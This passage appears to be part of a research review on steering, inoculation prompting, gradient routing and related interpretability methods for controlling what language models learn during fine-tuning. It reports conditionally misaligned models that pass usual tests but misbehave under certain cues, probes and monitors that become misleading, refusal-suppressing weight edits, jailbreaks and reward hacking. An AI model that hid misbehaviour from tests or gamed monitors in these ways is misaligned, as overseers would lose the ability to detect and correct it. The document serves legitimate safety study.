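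A model can also keep the unwanted behaviour but show it only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues trained and normally tested all their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, most of the remaining evil disappeared from the defended models.

| Training on strong "evil" data | Score under the training system prompt | Score under a different system prompt |
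|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Preventative steering, ε = 2 | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.6 | 1.2 |

The undefended model learned an unwanted behaviour that hardly depends on the system prompt. The defended models learned less of it, and most of what they did learn depends on the context they were trained in. A developer who tested the steered model only under the new prompt would conclude that the defence had almost completely worked, but the same model scores 33.3 under the old prompt.

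Changing the prompt also lowered scores after some defences that used the wrong trait. Scores fell by 51.1 points for models trained with sycophancy prompts, but by only 5.3 points for the model trained with a random vector.

Other experiments by Grant and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompts partly act as cues. They trained a model on evil responses written in capitals, using a single prompt that asked only for capitals. Its evil score was only 18% of the undefended model's. We would expect this if the model had linked much of what it learned to the presence of a prompt that accounted for part of it. But neutral and random prompts gave almost no protection in any training setup tested.

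Longer training weakened this protection as well. With the set of three evil prompts, the model's evil score was 9% of the undefended score after one epoch and 35% after three. In this case the harmless capitals habit also returned, with its share rising from 9% to 51%.

Work on conditional misalignment looks for contexts that bring the behaviour back, as some did in Betley and colleagues' original experiments. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment can remain in certain contexts after three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With the right cue, the model is as broadly misaligned as in the original experiments, even if it passes the usual tests. After inoculation, effective cues included the original prompt, similar prompts, prompts with the opposite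 meaning, and prompts that shared only a few words with it.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train its Claude models. But a developer can't tell how much conditional misalignment remains from a reduction measured without the relevant cues.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked at the model's activations in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, because wording is a poor guide to which prompts will bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five datasets of bad advice, with a prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. With an empty system prompt, an average of 1.2% of the inoculated 7B models' answers were misaligned, and restoring the malicious prompt raised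 the rate to 48.1%. Some of that increase may come from the models following the instruction, but less direct prompts about risky advice and unusual tips also brought misalignment back.

For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model began to answer and computed its similarity to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They compared this measure with the similarity between the texts of the prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly the prompts brought the behaviour back, where 1 means that both put the prompts in the same order. In the capitals experiment, the training data combined a foreign language with capital letters, and the inoculation prompt asked for capitals.

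| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The comparison somewhat favours activations, because the researchers swept the layers and chose the one with the highest correlation, while the text measure offered no similar choice. The gap for capitals is probably too wide for this to explain. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the results are correlational. Patching in an activation from the training context while leaving the prompt unchanged would test whether the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

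Preventative steering may leave less conditional behaviour than inoculation does. The 2026 experiments compared the two methods in four settings, and also tested the models with the inoculation prompt restored. With the prompt restored, steered models showed less of the unwanted behaviour than inoculated ones after training on language mixtures, sycophantic answers and obvious lies. After training on reward hacking, the two were about equal under the prompt, and the inoculated model was less misaligned than a model trained without a defence.

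This comparison is uneven because the steered models never trained with the inoculation prompt, and their equivalent cue is the steering vector. The experimenters restored the vector in the two tests of emergent misalignment, but in the obvious-lies test it produced little misalignment even in the original model and the undefended one. A weak response from the steered model in that test is therefore little evidence of whether it had learned to associate the behaviour with the vector. Most of the cues were also requests for the unwanted trait, so the tests would miss many less obvious cues.

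### Further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after applying a defence. The most detailed evidence on whether the effects last comes from a different kind of edit, which builds steering into the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made two such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one to suppress refusals and one to shorten answers. An earlier version appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*.

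To suppress refusals, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − ddᵀW

where d is a refusal direction of length one. The edited matrices can no longer write along d. Two of the five models received a weaker version that only reduced what the matrices wrote along it. Glass and colleagues then trained all the weights on ordinary data that happened to include a few examples opposed to the edit.

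| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the effect on refusals on average, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two methods used different datasets and settings, so this comparison doesn't show that either method generally undoes less of an edit's effect. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training opposed each edit. The supervised data contained written refusals but little that specifically encouraged long answers, and most of the length edit's effect remained. Glass and colleagues did not vary the number of opposing examples, which would test their explanation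 directly.

The edit itself stayed almost intact in the weights. Glass and colleagues measured its recovery as

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)

where the subscripts denote the fine-tuned, edited and original models. A value of 0 means that the matrices write no more strongly along d than they did just after the edit, and 1 means that they have returned to their original strength. The average over all runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02, even where refusals had largely returned. They conclude that the model recovered the behaviour through other pathways.

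A low ρ is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size. The updates along d were 2.9 times as large as those along random directions. They were nearly at right angles to the original pattern of weights, so the matrices may have begun to write along d in response to different inputs. Glass and colleagues did not remove d again after fine-tuning to see whether the refusals stopped, so refusal could have returned through other directions or through d in this new way.

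These results apply only indirectly to preventative steering and concept ablation, which leave no edit in the finished model. The models also already refused requests before the edit, and recovering an old behaviour may be easier than learning one that training had largely prevented. But the experiments show that later training can restore a behaviour while the edit meant to suppress it remains in place, so checking the weights cannot replace testing the model again.

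### Losing an independent check

Internal features are useful for checking a model partly because they can reveal something that its answers don't. Training on a feature can remove this benefit. Suppose half of a developer's models are misaligned, and a probe flags 90% of the misaligned ones and 10% of the others. If the probe doesn't flag a model, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 50% to 10%. But if the developer adds the probe's reading to the loss and training lowers it in every model, a low reading no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones.

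During BLOCK-EM's longer training, the penalty stayed near zero while about a third of the answers to held-out prompts became misaligned. A developer who relied on the penalty would have seen no warning.

Defenders of preventative steering reply that it doesn't optimise against a detector. The loss contains no term for the activation along the persona vector, so a low reading doesn't reduce the loss. This does distinguish steering from a penalty, and it gives some reason to trust other probes after steering.

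The persona vector itself is still an unreliable check. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the steered model had less activation along the evil vector than the original model but gave more evil answers. A monitor based on that vector would have rated the steered model as the safer of the two. Compensation for the vector is enough to make the reading misleading, even though nothing in training rewarded a low reading.

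The developer's choices can also bring back the problem. A developer who tries many vectors and strengths and keeps the model with the best probe reading is optimising against the probe by hand. This selection is much weaker than gradient descent, but the best reading will still tend to make the model look better than it is.

Inoculation prompting does not intervene on activations during training, so its advocates argue that interpretability remains closer to a held-out test. Work on conditional misalignment shows that such a test is useful. Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure, which was not used in training, helped identify the prompts under which an apparently well-behaved model became misaligned again.

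## Does control of a finished model show control of learning?

Much of the case for intervening on a direction during training comes from experiments on models with fixed weights. Researchers add the direction to the activations, see the behaviour change, and infer that the direction is a good place to intervene during training. This inference assumes that training data change the behaviour through the same direction.

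Control of a finished model doesn't show control of learning, as a model with two variables illustrates. Suppose a behaviour has strength u + v, where u and v are the activations along two directions and both start at 0. Fine-tuning raises u to 1 and leaves v at 0. Adding 1 to v in the original model produces the full behaviour, and subtracting 1 from v in the fine-tuned model removes it. So v passes a two-sided steering test, even though fine-tuning never changed it and ablating it during fine-tuning would not have stopped the model from learning the behaviour.

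Resetting v in the fine-tuned model to its value in the original model would reveal the mistake. This would change nothing, because v already has that value. Ordinary steering lacks this check because the experimenter chooses how far to move v.

### How large a push steering needs

If steering works by recreating an activation that the model would produce on its own, copying in that activation should also work, and so should a vector no larger than the natural change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested both predictions with function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. In one task, translation into Spanish, each prompt gave ten word pairs and then a new word. A shuffled version paired the same words wrongly, "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with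 "perro", so it no longer demonstrated translation. The researchers tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the shuffled prompt's final token.

For each of two models, they picked a task, layer and strength at which steering worked well, then tested them on 64 new prompts. As a reference, they copied in the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, which produced the right answer every time. The table gives the average gain in the right answer's log-probability relative to that of an alternative answer, as a share of the reference's gain.

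| Change at the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Four other directions, same length as the working vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

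Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the median difference between the activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. The effect depended on the vector's direction in Llama, but in Qwen three other directions built from task activations did slightly better than the function vector, and only a random one did much worse.

The single-layer copy may have failed because later layers can still read the wrongly paired words at earlier tokens and may overwrite what the experimenter copied in. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may hold the task elsewhere, spread it over several activations or build it further downstream. But their other tests also count against the idea that the vector writes a task into the model. When they subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, its effect disappeared, so the layers in between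 had not turned it into a lasting state. In another model, which they had trained to write out a state, edits to that state did change the later steps correctly, so an activation edit can do more than push a model towards an answer.

The mismatch in size is less of a worry for persona vectors, because Grant and colleagues' main setting adds only twice the average gap between evil and neutral responses. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scale an honesty vector similarly, so that one unit equals the gap between the average honest and dishonest responses. Even so, an addition of average size can be wrong for a particular token. In their experiments, adding the vector to every token reduced general capability more than two methods that edited only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. Preventative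 steering also adds its vector to every token, whether or not that token would carry the trait.

### A patch through an unused route

Interchange interventions avoid oversized pushes by using values from real inputs, but they can still produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always 0, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

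Suppose the experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching only the first unit or only the second doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between them changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second affects the output.

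Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the model names Mary as the recipient, partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in the eighth layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same test, with the reduction falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average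 came to prefer the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, dispute the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they point out that activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a valid direction will usually include a part with no effect. They apply the removal check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output. The patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even this direction would count as an illusion under the check.

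This counterexample works only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one makes the patch give 5 again, which weakens the point that Wu and colleagues expected it to strengthen. The patch also gives 5 for the disputed direction, because the network has a single output, which only one direction can affect. The check therefore can't separate the two directions in the toy network, so the argument has to rest on results from real models. The reply's better objection comes from GPT-2, where the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream.

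A route that a network doesn't use can still matter to a developer who wants to control learning. Suppose someone trains the toy network to output 2x, with the output weights frozen. The gradient for each remaining weight is proportional to its unit's output weight, so the weight into the second unit changes twice as fast as the weight into the third. Training ends with hidden units (x, 0.4x, 1.2x). The second unit, which the original network never used, accounts for 80% of the learned increase. An experimenter who correctly found that the original network uses the third unit, and chose to block learning there, would have picked the wrong place.

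### Specific on one test, unspecific on another

We also can't infer much from a vector's success about what else it changes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured the effects of steering across 67 behaviours in three models and found widespread, often asymmetric side effects. For example, steering behaviour A could increase B while steering B suppressed A. Grant and colleagues' evil and sycophancy vectors also had unequal effects on each other's traits during training.

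Whether a vector appears safe can depend on the test prompts. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, they included examples of such refusals when building the vectors. On Llama-8B-Instruct, compliance with the harmless requests rose by 4 to 10 percentage points. The safety score on plain harmful requests was 0.97 out of 1 before steering, and the methods changed it by between −0.10 and +0.01. When they added a jailbreak (a text designed to get around a model's safeguards) before the same requests, the score was 0.55 without steering and fell by 0.19 to 0.30 with it. Every method weakened resistance to jailbreaks on all four models tested.

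The effect of a steering vector also depends on its strength and context. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a vector meant to help with contradictions ruined performance on entailment at strengths of 1.5 or more, unless the experimenters applied it only to contradiction problems. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the reliability of steering varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. Confining a vector to the right cases is harder during fine-tuning, because every weight update made while the vector is applied affects the model on all inputs.

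Quite different vectors can also act through the same downstream circuits. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how several methods steer refusal and found that, at a given layer, the methods used functionally interchangeable circuits. The vectors mostly changed what information attention moves between tokens and had little effect on which tokens attend to which. Holding the attention scores fixed reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. A vector that steers refusal can act on these circuits, but fine-tuning may act on them at a different point.

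### Locating a fact and editing it

A related problem had come up earlier in research on factual knowledge. Researchers who wanted to replace a fact in a model, such as the location of a city, assumed they should first find the layer that stores it. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model loses the answer, then restores activations from a clean run at a few layers to see where the answer returns. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether how strongly restoring a layer brings back the answer predicts how well an edit works at that layer.

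They tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, editing each with a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix. At layer 6, the standard choice, the correlation between editing success and the tracing effect was −0.13. It would have been clearly positive if the tracing effect were a useful guide to editing. Across layers, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

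The edits achieved on average at least 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer except the last, which left little variance for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and for other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in any of these cases, and that maximum came from an artificial task that trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy inputs that tracing uses. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing is informative about where a model carries a fact, but that this is a different question from where a change would work best.

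Their result is closer to learning than steering experiments are, because some of the edits are small amounts of training. It shows that an optimiser can install a new answer in layers that don't appear to hold the old one. To explain how, Makelov and colleagues later showed that patching along one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, so such an edit can work through a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

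*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extended the problem from facts to behaviour. An established method for making a model more truthful uses probes to select 16 attention heads, then adds a steering vector at each. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this worked far better at the selected heads than at random ones, which looks like evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors with edits trained by gradient descent on pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, random sets of heads often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training without restriction to particular heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own.

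A random control can therefore mislead if the edit is too weak. The random heads failed at first because averaged vectors were poor edits, and gradient descent found effective edits that averaging missed. Fine-tuning also uses gradient descent, with far more freedom than Wang and Veitch allowed. If a single random head has about a one in five chance of being enough to teach truthfulness, blocking one location is unlikely to prevent a model from learning it.

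### An audit of trained gains

To test whether training works through a direction, researchers can identify the direction before training and then examine the trained models. Gupta and Gupta (2026) did this in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* for context grounding, the tendency to follow a document in the prompt when it contradicts what the model remembers. To find the direction, they averaged the layer 21 activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over questions where it followed the document and subtracted the average over questions where it answered from memory. They then trained the model in nine ways, using five versions of GRPO, three kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DPO on preference pairs. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones.

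On 1,089 questions, the original model followed the document in 55.8% of the cases where it clearly chose one answer. GRPO raised this rate to between 56.3% and 59.5%, SFT on conflicting documents to 62.0%, and DPO to 64.6%. On a dataset matching its training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

Steering the original model with the direction produced part of the effect without training. On a smaller set of 137 questions, the original model followed the document on 64, the steered model on 80 and the DPO model on 104. Steering therefore recovered 16 of DPO's 40 additional answers, or 40%. At the strength used, steering changed the model's output probabilities by more than the researchers' limit. The largest strength that passed all their checks on side effects recovered 35%, while random directions of the same length recovered nothing. Compared with subtracting a random direction,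 subtracting the steering direction from the trained models reduced document-following from 70.1% to 42.5% after DPO and from 67.2% to 26.7% after SFT on conflicts.

The 40% depends on how far the experimenter can push the original model along the direction. It doesn't measure how far DPO moved the activations, so it shouldn't be read as the share of DPO's gain that passes through the direction. In the model with u and v, suppose that DPO raises the total by 10 and that the experimenter can add at most 4 along v before the output deteriorates. Steering then recovers 40% whether DPO raised only v or only u, but the true share is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

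Recovered fractions from different interventions can also overlap. A prompt telling the original model to rely on the document brought it to 76 of the 137 questions. By the same formula, that is 30% of DPO's gain, but it doesn't mean that 30% of DPO's effect passes through the prompt.

The subtraction results have a similar weakness, because subtracting v also cancels a gain that came through u. The subtracted vector was large, about half the length of a typical activation, and subtracting it left the DPO model without a clear choice on 41% of questions, up from 27%. The effect also depended on the layer. In a Llama model, subtraction reduced document-following by 19.6 percentage points at layer 15 but only 1.8 at layer 21.

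Gupta and Gupta add two kinds of evidence that don't rely on steering. First, they removed attention heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most. Seven or eight of the original model's top eight were also in the top eight of every trained model they examined, while a task that tested recall from memory shared none of them. Second, they recomputed the direction during DPO, and its cosine similarity with the original stayed at 0.968 or more while grounding improved. These results make it plausible that training reused mechanisms the model already had. But the direction's stability doesn't show that DPO moved representations along it, and DPO could have changed what reaches the eight heads in some other way. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that they can't rule out new computation along directions they didn't measure.

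The GRPO models are the most direct evidence that training may not teach a model a behaviour even when steering can produce it. They started from the same model, with the same direction available, and steering along it worked, but none of the five versions improved grounding much. Four of them didn't reward grounding directly. The fifth rewarded answers taken from the conflicting document, and it gained only 0.8 percentage points. This may be partly because, in 61.3% of cases in the training data, all the sampled answers to a question earned the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to reinforce.

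### Evidence that helps to predict a training result

How much a steering result helps depends on the method it is meant to support. Preventative steering needs a vector that supplies the trait during training so that the weights don't have to learn it. Steering the original model tests this fairly directly, since a vector that can't produce the trait there would do little to replace what the weights would otherwise learn. Failure is therefore good evidence against a vector, but success is weaker evidence for it, because the vector may also have other effects and some persona vectors have failed in training.

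Concept ablation and penalties on latents work only if the model has no good substitute for the blocked features, which steering can't show. The results on random heads and on editing facts count against these methods in particular. So far, ablating a direction in a finished fine-tuned model has been a poor predictor of how well ablation during training works, though it seems more relevant than steering. It worked much less well than ablation during training in Nadaf's experiment, and better in the experiments of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues.

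A better prediction combines how far fine-tuning moves a feature with how much each unit of movement changes the learned behaviour. Multiplying the two gives a first approximation of the feature's contribution to that behaviour. For example, a latent that moves by 0.1 and adds 20 points of misalignment per unit contributes 2 points, while one that moves by 2 and adds half a point per unit contributes 1. Ranking latents by movement alone or by steering effect alone can therefore put the wrong one first. This may be why BLOCK-EM did better with latents that had both shifted in fine-tuning and passed steering tests than with those that had shifted the most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution method multiplies similar quantities for a single response.

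The effect per unit has to be measured with a push of realistic size, because the model may respond differently to pushes of other sizes. Size also determines how much a successful test should change a developer's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a very large push would succeed for 90% of the directions that training uses and 60% of those it doesn't. Success would then multiply the odds that training uses a direction by 1.5. If a push no larger than the shift from fine-tuning succeeds for 60% of the directions that training uses and only 10% of the others, success multiplies the odds by 6. Resetting the feature in the fine-tuned model to its value before fine-tuning is a test of the second kind, because the change is exactly as large as the shift.

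## Can training create a representation that is known to be used?

It is hard to show that fine-tuning works through a direction that researchers identified beforehand. Developers can instead choose an internal location, train the model to represent a chosen variable there, and then test whether the model uses that representation.

### Training on swaps

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The developer writes a causal model of the task and an alignment that specifies which neurons should carry each variable. At each training step, the developer makes the same swap from a source input to a base input in both the network and the causal model. The loss measures the difference between their outputs.

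Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The causal model computes the partial sum S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The network has two hidden units and outputs their total, and the developer assigns S to the first unit. After ordinary training, the units happen to be

h₁ = x + 0.5y and h₂ = 0.5y + z

The network gets every sum right, although h₁ isn't the partial sum. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 6, 5). The source's partial sum is 10, so swapping it into the base makes the causal model output 10 + 3 = 13. In the network, h₁ is 7 on the source and h₂ is 4 on the base, so swapping h₁ gives 7 + 4 = 11.

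Let p be the weight on y in h₁ and q the weight on y in h₂. The ordinary loss is zero whenever p + q = 1, so it doesn't distinguish between these solutions. After a swap, the error is q × (base y − source y), which here is 0.5 × (2 − 6) = −2. The error is zero for every pair only when q = 0 and p = 1, which makes h₁ exactly x + y. The swaps also penalise extra copies of the partial sum, because any part of it in h₂ would keep its base value after the swap and make the output wrong.

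When the loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this as the two having the same counterfactual behaviour. In Geiger and colleagues' example, one training step on one swap raised a small network's agreement with the causal model from 81.25% to 100% of swaps without changing its ordinary answers.

### What the swaps achieved

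The 2021 experiments used small networks by current standards. In one, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit indicated which of the other three the network should name. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images contained those missing combinations. The table gives percentages on the test images.

| Training | Right answers | Agreement with the causal model after swaps |
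|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Ordinary, with parts of images swapped to make new examples | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.09 | 16.88 |

Interchange intervention training (IIT) worked only when the researchers also swapped values between positions, which exposed the later layers to the missing combinations. Without those swaps, the network matched the causal model on 99.47% of swaps between training images but still failed on the test images. A location in the network can therefore carry its variable correctly throughout training but fail to carry it on new inputs.

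Swapping parts of the images worked nearly as well, so this task gives little reason to prefer internal swaps. The two methods differed more on a language task, in which the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Training on recombined sentences gave perfect accuracy but very low agreement after internal swaps, while IIT brought both close to 100% when the researchers aligned the variable with layer 6 or later. Two models can therefore behave the same on held-out data even though only one uses the intended variable in the intended place.

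Results were weaker in a navigation task, where the network turned commands into movements on a grid. On movements in a new direction, IIT scored 0.26%. Adding an objective that trained classifiers to read the variables from the aligned neurons raised the score to 14.72%.

Later researchers applied IIT to other tasks whose structure they could write down. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) used it to teach language models about the letters inside their tokens, for tasks such as reversing and unscrambling words. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports IIT on a chosen layer of a language model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used it to predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes, and noted that different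 mappings between the causal model and the network can give different results.

### A written state that the model computes from

Alongside their function-vector tests, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. They trained it on the text alone, without swaps, and located the internal variable afterwards.

Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. Each new move keeps or flips the hidden bit, depending on the move and the visible part. The researchers ran the experiment with two sets of rules, one from the quaternion group Q₈ and one from the dihedral group D₈, which are both mathematical groups with eight elements.

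They edited the layer 12 activation at the token where the trace states the hidden bit. They estimated a subspace of 16 directions from average activations in different states, then shifted the activation within that subspace by the average difference between the current state and the state with the same visible part but the opposite hidden bit. They left the written text unchanged, so it still showed the original bit.

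If the model computes from the edited value, the next bit should be the one that the next move produces from the edited state. This happened 80% of the time with Q₈ and 91% with D₈. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions outside the estimated subspace, produced that bit about 2% of the time.

An edit could also reach these scores by pushing the model towards a particular answer. To test this, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. Suppose the edit turns the bit from 1 to 0, and one move keeps the bit while another flips it. A model that computes from the edited value should write 0 after the first move and 1 after the second, whereas a push towards "0" would produce 0 after both. Answers fitted the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points with Q₈ and 68 with D₈.

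In another test, they inserted an activation from a real run whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases with Q₈ and 90% with D₈, and the old run's continuation in the rest. So the model usually applied the current move to the state supplied by the inserted activation, rather than repeating the old answer.

A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in every model, because the token itself states the bit. But the same edit left two comparison models at chance: the original Qwen model and one fine-tuned to give only the final state. Information can therefore be equally readable in several models and affect the next step in only one. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the internal variable, because neither comparison model had learned to write the running states. The result held in a second model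 family, with 93% and 94% agreement in Mistral-7B.

On Q₈, function-vector steering produced the desired next state in 64.3% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for the edit to the hidden bit. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the 16-direction subspace, so most of it was outside the identified variable, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

The tests have a gap because the task's variable has only two values, and changing it always reverses the correct next bit, whatever the move. A model could therefore also pass by reversing its answer whenever the activation disagreed with the written text. That seems a strange thing to learn, but using a variable with more values would rule it out.

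Agreement was lower when the model wrote the earlier states itself, at 66% for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, against a preset success threshold of 70%. Later states also usually followed the edited branch, but this is weaker evidence because the model can continue from the text once it has written one changed state.

### Giving the unwanted behaviour a place of its own

IIT and the state experiment both depend on a rule for what should happen after an edit. Gradient routing needs only labels on some of the training data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which part of a network learns from which examples by masking gradients. For an activation h, the model computes

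h′ = m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h)

Here m is a list of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The forward pass is unchanged because h′ equals h, but only the entries where m is 1 receive a gradient. When training on examples of an unwanted capability, the developer sets m to 1 for a few chosen neurons and to 0 for the rest of the layer, then deletes the chosen neurons after training.

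Grant and colleagues deleted a gradient component on all the data, but this hardly reduced what their model learned. Gradient routing may do better because it leaves a region of the network where the model can still learn the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed mechanism absorption. Training on labelled examples creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features also help to predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

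A language model with 303 million parameters showed signs of absorption after training that routed only the token "California" to one number in the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that number afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which were not routed.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, 20 tokens related to virology were routed to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on texts relevant to biological weapons and by 1.939 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was general. The damage became selective after the model was briefly trained on ordinary text to repair it and then retrained on two of the texts relevant to biological weapons. The loss was then 0.182 above its original level on those texts and 0.032 above it on web text.

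In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the gradients of the weights rather than the activations. Masking activation gradients still lets some weights outside the chosen region learn from the labelled examples, and it distorts the gradients for earlier layers. In their method, labelled examples of the unwanted knowledge update only the reserved weights. On some examples known to be harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them. All other examples update all the weights.

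Researchers measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the network by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million.

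A model that behaves well after a deletion could still contain the knowledge in suppressed form, so the researchers also tested how quickly a model could relearn it. They removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. This took 350 steps, the same number as for a model trained without biology and neighbouring subjects. A model treated with a standard unlearning method after training needed only 50 steps. Slow relearning is much better evidence than a high loss that the remaining weights lack the knowledge, although part of the delay may come from the model's slightly weaker general ability.

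### Routing reward hacking

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They add two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags a response as a hack, only the adapter marked for deletion learns from it. Unflagged responses update both. The model also trains on a separate task with the adapter marked for deletion switched off, so that the other adapter works alone.

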